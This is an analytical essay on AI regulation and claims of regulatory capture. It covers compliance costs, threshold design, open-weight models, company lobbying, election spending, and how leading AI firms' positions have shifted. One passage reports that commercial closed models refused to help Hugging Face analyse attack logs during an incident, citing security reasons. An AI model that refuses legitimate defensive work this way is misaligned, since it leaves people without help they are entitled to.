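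Cohere has its own interest in this debate. It sells models that customers run on their own computers, and it had a rush of enquiries in June after US export controls took Anthropic's best models offline, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). In September it agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha, one of the developers that had pressed for a lighter EU AI Act, in a deal valuing the combined company at roughly $20 billion. In an earlier statement to the US Senate, Gomez suggested that encouraging public bodies to buy from newer AI companies would help to prevent capture, a policy that would also have helped Cohere.

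### What compliance costs

Defenders of start-ups like to say that compliance adds 17% to the cost of an AI system. Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) gives about this figure. It seems to come from a 2021 study of the EU AI Act by Laurer and colleagues, which *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites for a cost of "up to" 17%. If so, the Fortune article presents a maximum as a typical value. The 2021 draft of the Act also had no rules for frontier models, so the study can't be used to estimate the cost of publishing a safety framework.

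Many of the start-ups' complaints are also about other laws. Fortune's examples are rules on hiring software in California, Colorado and New York City. At a June roundtable sponsored by a start-up lobby group, Phaselaw's chief executive complained that a company can hardly comply with every privacy law that applies to it, according to Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* (2026). These burdens may well be real, but repealing SB 53 would not relieve them.

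A closer comparison is a reporting rule for AI developers that the US Commerce Department proposed. Officials expected compliance to take 333 hours. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, from the think tank AEI, checks that figure against estimates from three chatbots, which range from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. Chatbots' guesses are poor evidence, but even the highest comes to only $228,000 at an assumed $200 an hour.

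Training costs far more. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at around $100 million, and *SB 53 FAQs* puts it in the high tens of millions. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), frontier training programmes in 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and models of late 2027 may cost one to three billion.

Suppose a much heavier set of duties requires a company to employ 20 compliance staff at $400,000 each and spend $7 million on audits and outside evaluations, for a total of $15 million a year. The table compares both compliance costs with the cost of training one model a year.

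| Cost of training | Reporting only ($228,000) | Heavy duties ($15 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 23% | 1,500% |
| $100 million | 0.2% | 15% |
| $300 million | 0.1% | 5% |

The first two premises therefore hold. The costs are largely fixed, and a large lab could easily afford the reporting costs. If the law applied to a developer that spends $1 million on a model, heavy duties would ruin it. The difficult case is a newcomer that spends $100 million, because a 15% cost is a real handicap against a company with billions in revenue.

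Delay may cost a new lab more than staff and auditors do. Suppose a new lab spends $20 million a month and has enough money for ten months. If it must wait a month for permission to release its only product, it loses a tenth of its remaining time, while an established lab keeps selling its previous model. The state laws impose no such wait, but giving a regulator the power to block releases could.

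### Whom the rules would reach

Whether small rivals have to pay these costs depends on the thresholds. The table shows how several rules and proposals would apply to three invented companies. The first is a start-up that adapts somebody else's model. The second is a small lab that has trained its own model with 10^24 FLOP, for about $1 million. The third is a new lab that has trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP and spends $1.2 billion a year on research, but has $50 million in revenue.

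| Rule or proposal | Start-up adapting a model | Small lab | Well-funded new lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None, unless it uses over a third of the original compute | Basic duties | All duties |
| California, New York and Illinois | None | None | Basic duties |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | None | None | All duties |
| Anthropic's 2026 plan | None | None | All duties |
| Google's 2026 plan | None | None | All duties |

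The third premise is therefore mostly false for small companies under the American rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither the California nor the New York law is meant to apply to small developers. Exempt companies may still pay a lawyer to confirm they are exempt. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the compute used for each.

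The premise is more plausible for the well-funded new lab, which is the sort of company most likely to challenge OpenAI or Anthropic. Appenzeller and Perault wanted thresholds based on revenue because a start-up may have to spend heavily on training long before it sells anything. Four months later California enacted a revenue threshold of $500 million. Appenzeller and Perault had suggested a much higher one, and mentioned a Texas proposal that set it at $100 billion. In 2025 a threshold of $100 billion would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic along with the start-ups. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, because someone could use a model to help make a weapon whether or not its developer has any customers.

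A fixed threshold can also cover more developers over time. In 2023 a campaign group proposed requiring government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters. Appenzeller and Perault pointed out that within two years this rule would have covered almost every serious developer. The same could happen with compute thresholds. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2025 would cost $25 million in 2029. The revenue test would still exempt small firms from the states' heavier duties, but more of them would be subject to the basic ones.

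The cost of training is already a much larger barrier to newcomers than any of these rules. Vipra and Korinek expected it to push the frontier towards a natural monopoly, with fierce competition among the models behind it. On this view, most of the companies that the thresholds exempt would not compete at the frontier even without regulation. In August, though, Ferguson said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*. If he is right, compliance will become a larger share of the cost of entering the market, and the charge of capture will get stronger.

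### Rules that an open-weight developer can't obey

Some regulatory duties would be impossible for open-weight developers to meet. A company that has published a model's weights can't monitor how people use the model, recall it or stop anyone from training the safeguards away. A law that required every developer to monitor misuse or be able to shut down all copies would in effect ban open-weight models. The final text of SB 1047 avoided this by requiring a shutdown capability only for models under the developer's control.

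Duties that apply before release are easier for open-weight developers to meet, because any developer can test a model, publish a safety framework and protect the weights until launch day. But a test that sets the same standard for everyone can still have very unequal results. Suppose two companies build equally capable models, each able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and each adds a filter that blocks nearly all such requests. The company that hosts its model might pass, but the one that wants to publish its weights should fail, because users can remove the filter within days. The test therefore forbids open release only for models with that ability. For other models, it requires some money and a little time.

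How much this matters depends on how many models turn out to have such abilities. Open-weight developers lose little if only a few do, but if every frontier model eventually does, these developers will have to stay behind the frontier permanently, and companies that sell closed models will gain.

The case for accepting that is that nobody can undo an open release. Suppose a flaw in a model gives attackers a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. A company that hosts the model and fixes the flaw after three months exposes the public to a risk of about 0.25%. If the company instead publishes the weights and people use the flawed version for five years, the risk is about 5%, 20 times as high. Testers also have to allow for future tools and techniques that might get more out of the model than they can.

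The argument for restricting open-weight models is much weaker when a comparable model is already available to download. An American company that publishes a model no better than an existing Chinese one adds little to what attackers can do, and stopping the release would mostly hurt the company's customers. The main risk comes from the first release of a model with a new dangerous ability, wherever that happens. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks as credible, but says that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

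### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, while US officials were debating what to do about Chinese open-weight models, technology companies published a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first to sign. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although they sell mostly closed models. Cohere, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz also signed, but Anthropic did not. Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 organisations among the signatories.

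The signatories argued that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and that the added competition pushes prices down. Customers also keep control of their data and avoid the risk of depending on one supplier. Anthropic's customers had just faced this risk when the June export controls cut them off within hours, while anyone running downloaded weights could have kept working.

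On safety, the signatories conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified copies are hard to trace. They answered that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The attack on Hugging Face that month supports the point about defenders. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so it used open models on its own computers. Developers of closed models could fix this by giving verified defenders fuller access, but a victim can't wait during an attack for a supplier to check its credentials.

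Dario Amodei replied a few days later in a post that Anthropic published. He wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. He wanted compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with a full exemption for less capable ones, including those from start-ups and universities. Tests would show whether open models are more dangerous, so nobody would have to assume it. He also mentioned new training methods that might make open models safer.

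Amodei disputed the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, because he fears that attackers will have the advantage in biology. The signatories have no real answer to this, since nearly all their examples are about software. But Amodei's plan also has a gap, as he admits that the testing would have to be global to work, and so China would have to take part. Until it does, an American test would hold back American open-weight developers while Chinese ones kept publishing their models.

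### Zuckerberg's case against concentration

In his August essay, Mark Zuckerberg made a safety argument against concentrating control of AI. If a few people, companies or governments hold the most powerful AI, he argued, everyone else will be worse off whatever those few intend. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him as writing, "There is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence." He proposes spreading the technology so widely that people can compete with and check one another, and together balance the power of businesses and governments.

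The danger Zuckerberg describes is serious, and Amodei shares part of his worry. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its people. Both support export controls on chips, but Zuckerberg would also have models distributed widely at home.

Publishing weights may not spread power very far. A person with a copy of a large model still needs computers to run it, and Meta has far more of those than its users do. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, Meta plans to give everyone free or affordable access, but customers who want more computing would bid for it in an auction, where rich organisations can outbid individuals. Muse Glimmer, the open model that Meta released with the essay, is small enough to run on a laptop. Meta also promised to publish a version of its more powerful Muse Spark,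 but did not commit to publishing everything it builds. Chan and Ortutay quoted a critic who supports open-source AI but objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems it designed.

Market concentration can also help safety in some ways and harm it in others. Vipra and Korinek pointed out that a few dominant producers may feel less pressure to rush models out and may take more account of the harm they could cause. They also warned that dominance gives producers more influence over their regulators. They concluded that governments should keep the market open to challengers and regulate the leading developers somewhat like public utilities. Zuckerberg's argument supports keeping the market open, but it gives no reason to oppose regulating the leading developers, since Meta would be at least as powerful without regulation.

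Nobody can say whether a monopoly or an epidemic is the greater danger. Courts and voters can't undo an epidemic but may be able to break up a monopoly, though perhaps not one that has far better AI than anyone else.

### Capture or sincere support?

Anthropic would probably profit from strict testing of open-weight models, since it sells closed ones, but that does not settle whether the testing is a good idea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs ten labs $15 million each a year and, by discouraging competitors, raises their customers' bills by another $100 million, which the labs collect however much harm the rule averts. Not counting the labs' extra income, the public is $150 million a year better off if the rule averts $400 million of expected harm a year, and $150 million worse off if it averts only $100 million.

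*Examining Regulatory Capture in AI Governance* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as industry influence that leads to policies that harm the public interest. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to show that a rule is harmful to the public as well as profitable for companies. Opponents of regulation such as Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz also have financial interests, so rejecting arguments on that ground alone would rule out nearly every argument in the debate.

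Companies' motives still matter, because legislators rely on companies for much of what they know about AI. But much of the evidence people cite fits both self-interest and sincere concern. Anthropic's plan, for example, covers well-funded new labs that have no revenue yet. A company trying to block rivals would want that, and so would one that sincerely believed such labs were dangerous. Anthropic's support for rules that match its existing practice is equally ambiguous.

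Better evidence would come from cases where the two motives pull apart:

- A company that wants to keep rivals out should welcome strict rules that it can afford. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI stopped advocating licences just as its competitors were multiplying.
- A sincere company should accept costs that its rivals escape. Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks while nobody else had to, and it still wanted the government to be able to block releases after the government had blocked its own.
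- A sincere company should also support measures that make entry easier, such as published criteria for evaluators, shared tests and help with the cost of evaluation. Anthropic has endorsed a common fund to pay evaluators. It has also offered to exempt less capable models, but that costs it little, because their developers are not its main competitors.
- The strongest sign of capture would be a company asking for a threshold just low enough to catch a particular rival, or for a test that only its own kind of model could pass.

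Anthropic's leaked October draft does not fit neatly into any of these. It would have overridden state rules and made it hard for a court to suspend a model, reducing the burden on every frontier developer, including Anthropic's rivals. That may have served Anthropic's interests, but it would not have kept anyone out of the market.

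## Public positions compared with lobbying

Anthropic's October draft became public only because somebody leaked it. A company can ask for one thing in an essay and another in a legislator's office, and outsiders usually see only the essay. They can compare it with other kinds of evidence, each with its own weaknesses:

- Essays and testimony tell the public what a company says it believes. But supporting "regulation" commits a company to very little until there is a bill.
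- Letters on named bills are more useful, because anyone can check them against the text. Companies choose which bills to write about, though, and a silent company may agree, not care, or prefer to let others object.
- Lobbying disclosures give the money spent and the subjects raised, but not what the company asked for. US federal filings also leave out lobbying in state capitals, where legislators wrote SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.
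- A trade association's statement gives the association's position, which some members may not share.
- Campaign money reveals which candidates a donor prefers, but not always why. An executive's own donation may not reflect the company's view either.

Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reported that OpenAI lobbied in the third quarter of 2026 on antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. In September, Chris Lehane had said that OpenAI needed no antitrust waiver to discuss safety with its rivals. OpenAI's filing for the quarter doesn't show whether the company was asking for something it publicly said it didn't need or only asking officials what the law allows.

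### What researchers have found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most direct research on how AI companies influence US policy. It draws on 17 anonymous interviews with policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The researchers showed the experts a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting (steering what officials discuss and how they think about it) came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10, and control of information in 9.

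Most of the experts worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most did not think industry had already captured US policy.

The experts disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for rules. One believed that some companies sincerely wanted to protect public health and safety. Another believed that large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

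Wei and colleagues also wrote that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. This is plausible, but they based it on two press articles, including TIME's report on OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, rather than on their interviews. None of the experts they interviewed worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time, so the experts were judging companies' motives from outside. Only four experts counted donations and gifts as an important channel of influence, but the interviews took place before AI companies and their executives put far more money into elections.

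Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that a company can also use its safety work to oppose oversight. The company first describes its tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, then calls the science of testing too "nascent" for binding rules. Governments and universities help improve the tests, which makes the voluntary system look more respectable and a law less urgent. Yew and Judge find the word "nascent" in OpenAI's 2023 advice to the US government and the same idea in Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047.

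Both claims can be true. A test may be good enough to guide a company that can replace it next month, but not to write into a statute. A company that makes this argument sincerely should be able to say when the argument will stop applying. Anthropic gave a rough date in 2024, while Google was still objecting in 2026 that testing standards did not exist. Yew and Judge analyse how the argument works without sampling companies or laws, so they can't say how often anyone uses it to avoid regulation. They also accept that the safety techniques may work.

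Written comments to regulators are easier to count than private meetings. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Tran and colleagues found little sign that businesses overwhelm officials with technical evidence that nobody else can match, which is one worry about such comments. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research papers about eight times as often.

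Citations are a rough measure of evidence, since a company can describe its own experience without citing anything. The study's business category includes companies of every kind, not just AI developers, and the study did not record what each comment asked for. It found that trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may be leaving the legal arguments to their associations.

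The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to comparing what companies say with what they do. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. The index does not cover Microsoft. The institute concluded that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior".

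It also criticised Anthropic, which has weakened its own promises even as its warnings have become sharper. Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%, but in February 2026 Anthropic replaced binding promises, including one about pausing, with industry-wide recommendations that it does not commit to following alone. The change fits Amodei's argument that no company can slow down by itself, and it also lets Anthropic keep developing its models.

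These grades do not measure lobbying, because engagement with legislation is only one of the 37 indicators and the experts could give it as much or as little weight as they liked. Mistral received the lowest grade, 0.33, although its lobbying for lighter rules in Brussels was consistent with its chief executive's public dismissal of extreme risks.

The Future of Life Institute's summaries of company positions also need checking. In late 2025, the institute wrote that OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 because requirements such as outside evaluations and incident reports would hinder innovation. In its letter on the bill, OpenAI hardly discussed such requirements and argued mainly that the risks the bill addressed were a federal matter.

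### Lobbying in Washington

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for work related to AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. The table gives recent totals for individual companies. The third-quarter figures come from Infobae and, for Meta, from Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, and the first-quarter figures come from Tech Oversight, a campaign group.

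| Company | Spending on federal lobbying | Quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | Third |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1 million | First |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | First |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | Third |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | Third |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | Third |
| X (Elon Musk's social network) | $0.19 million | First |

Anthropic has outspent OpenAI on lobbying in every quarter of 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reported $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI in the first half of the year. Through the third quarter, Anthropic had spent about $5.6 million and OpenAI about $3.75 million.

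These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, so they don't measure how much it cares about AI rules. Meta's $5.9 million, almost three times Anthropic's total, also covers lobbying on privacy, online safety, trade and digital taxes. Nvidia's agenda included export controls, 6G networks and quantum computing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). The totals also aren't strictly comparable, because Nvidia uses a different accounting method from Anthropic and OpenAI.

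Anthropic was spending more on lobbying than OpenAI while publicly asking for a government power to block releases. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore oversimplifying when he said, according to Infobae, that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. Anthropic's leaked draft suggests, though, that its lobbyists may ask for less than the company does in its essays. As Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) pointed out, the filings don't show whether a company supported or opposed a particular provision, or whether it got its way.

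Companies also share lobbyists. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter. Thirty of them worked at outside firms that represented at least two of the six. Some lobbyists may therefore have clients who disagree about the same bill.

### The 2026 elections

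Campaign money gives a clearer idea of what donors want. Two rival networks of political committees spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, founded one of them, Leading the Future, with Andreessen Horowitz in August 2025. By the following summer it had raised more than $125 million, according to the Future of Life Institute. It supports candidates of both parties who want a national framework for AI and opposes "burdensome regulation", a term it applies to safety testing before release and liability requirements. Lehane says that OpenAI itself does not fund any super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

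The other network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit in the network that planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own. Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, says that Anthropic barred the use of its money for election activity. That condition matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's research and policy advertising, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

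Meta set up separate committees in 2025 to influence state elections. Tech Oversight put the technology industry's contributions to super PACs for the midterms at more than $190 million.

The two AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. One of the main contests was in New York's 12th congressional district, where spending for and against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, came to $21.3 million. Whatever the result, legislators considering similar bills in other states would have noticed the spending.

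Before the general election, the networks' spending fell to about $8.5 million, and only about 5% of their direct spending went to competitive races. Most candidates in safe seats would have won anyway, so the number of winners the networks backed is a poor measure of what the money achieved. The Intercept linked the retreat to public anger about data centres and worries about jobs. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three quarters said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate. Poll answers don't always predict votes, but candidates seem to have responded. The Intercept's Matt Sledge said that general-election candidates were presenting themselves as more committed to AI safety.

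Leading the Future does not seem to have got the Congress it wanted. A month after the election, none of the three serious bills on frontier AI had passed, but all of them would let the government block dangerous models.

### Six companies' positions over time

The next table compares each company's general position with what it did about particular laws. Changes are relative to the company's earlier position. The entries for xAI include Musk's own statements, because the company has said very little.

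| Company and period | General position | Named laws and bills | Change, and the reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022–23 | License models above a certain capability (May 2023) | EU AI Act: don't class general-purpose models as high-risk (2022) | GPT-3 is not high-risk "by itself" |
| OpenAI, 2024–25 | Heavy-handed prior approval would be "disastrous" (May 2025) | Opposed SB 1047 (2024); no public position on SB 53 (2025) | Changed: the race with China; catastrophic risks are a federal matter |
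| OpenAI, 2026 | Compulsory federal tests, but no veto (June) | Supported SB 315; opposed the Massachusetts evaluations; supported the FRONTIER Act's audit clause | Changed on state laws: matching laws can become a national standard |
| Anthropic, 2023–24 | Test models before release (July 2023) | SB 1047: asked for amendments, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Changed: the amendments met some of its requests |
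| Anthropic, 2025 | Start with transparency | Supported SB 53; opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws | Testing was too immature for strict rules; AI won't wait for Congress |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Let the government block releases (June) | Supported SB 315 and the Massachusetts evaluations; circulated a weaker federal draft (October) | Changed: evidence of catastrophic risk had emerged. On the draft: some in Congress want limits on other regulation |
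| Google, 2023–24 | Regulate high-risk uses (October 2023) | Opposed SB 1047 | California would become a bad place to develop AI |
| Google, 2025–26 | Standards and audits for frontier models (June 2026) | Signed the EU Code; opposed the Massachusetts evaluations | Changed: frontier models need their own rules. On Massachusetts: no testing standards exist |
| Meta, 2023–24 | Fears of extinction are premature (LeCun, 2023) | Opposed SB 1047 | No benchmarks for the required tests |
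| Meta, 2025–26 | No review before release, but early access for the government (August 2026) | Refused to sign the EU Code | Partly changed: early access would help to repair important computer systems |
| Microsoft, 2022–23 | License powerful models and data centres (May 2023) | EU AI Act: no section on general-purpose AI (2022), then accepted a documentation duty (2023) | Changed, while still arguing that developers can't foresee most uses |
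| Microsoft, 2025–26 | Criticised US "regulation without transparent or complete rules" | Signed the EU Code | No clear change |
| xAI, 2023–24 | AI might "kill us all" (Musk, 2023) | Musk said California should probably pass SB 1047 | No change: Musk had called for oversight since 2014 |
| xAI, 2025–26 | Slow development down (Musk, September 2026) | Signed only the EU Code's safety chapter; sued over Colorado's AI Act; no public position on SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 | No clear change; the Code's copyright rules were "over-reach" |

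### Why companies say one thing and lobby for another

The strongest evidence of hypocrisy is OpenAI's position in 2026. In June the company asked for mandatory federal testing of the most capable models, while its president, Greg Brockman, was backing a political network that campaigns against testing before release. Lehane can fairly say that the money isn't OpenAI's. But Brockman also signed the White House Accord on OpenAI's behalf, and legislators who negotiate with the company are unlikely to forget that he can pay for their opponents' advertisements.

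An older charge of inconsistency against OpenAI is weaker. Critics contrast Altman's request for licences in May 2023 with the company's earlier lobbying in Brussels. OpenAI could reasonably hold both positions, because its 2022 white paper was about GPT-3 and Altman wanted licences only for models above a certain level of capability.

OpenAI's request for licences is harder to reconcile with its opposition a year later to SB 1047, which required less. OpenAI said such rules should be federal, but that explanation is less convincing because by 2025 it had stopped asking for federal licences.

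A company may also support regulation and sincerely dislike a particular bill. Readers can judge its sincerity by what it does when legislators fix the problem. Anthropic asked for specific amendments to SB 1047, got some of them and softened its position. By contrast, the trade groups in SIIA's coalition were still complaining about a "required" safety determination three weeks after legislators had made it optional. OpenAI's objection to the Massachusetts evaluations falls between these cases, because OpenAI soon supported a demanding federal audit, but in a bill much further from becoming law.

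People within the same company sometimes take different positions. According to the AI Safety Index, Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, while Google's leaders do not. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in Paris in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed an eventual veto over model releases, a month after Google had published a plan without one. Such differences can arise without anyone being insincere, but they mean that legislators shouldn't treat an essay by Hassabis as a promise about what Google's lobbyists will say. Some OpenAI employees also disagreed with their company and signed the 2024 letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to approve SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed.

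Trade associations make companies' positions even harder to determine. The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 315, and the Future of Life Institute lists this under both Google and Meta because they are members. The institute records no separate statement on the bill from either company. TechNet, another association that represents Google, opposed SB 53, arguing that the bill's disclosures could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses. A member may disagree with its association or may not have been paying attention. But some experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that large companies have more control over these groups, and one called the appearance of industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence". A large company can benefit from its association's lobbying without taking a public position itself.

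Several cases count against the cynical reading that AI companies' public support for regulation is insincere. Musk supported SB 1047 although it would have covered xAI's large models. xAI's later lawsuit over Colorado's law doesn't contradict this, because that law was not mainly about frontier safety. OpenAI supported compulsory audits in Illinois, which much of the industry opposed, even though the audits will cost it money and expose its records to outsiders. Within about a year, Microsoft went from opposing EU rules on general-purpose AI to proposing licences in the United States, but the release of ChatGPT in between would have been a good reason to reconsider.

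Anthropic has the best claim to a real change of mind, because it said in 2024 when it expected to want stricter rules and then asked for them roughly on time. The main evidence against this is its October draft. Anthropic says it was writing something Congress might pass, and a company can honestly support a weak bill because it thinks a strong one will fail. But any lobbyist can say that, and outsiders can't check it until there is a stronger bill to support. There are now three in Congress, all of which would leave stronger state laws in place, unlike Anthropic's draft. Its explanation will look sound if it lobbies for one of them, but will be much harder to believe if it keeps pressing for its own draft instead.
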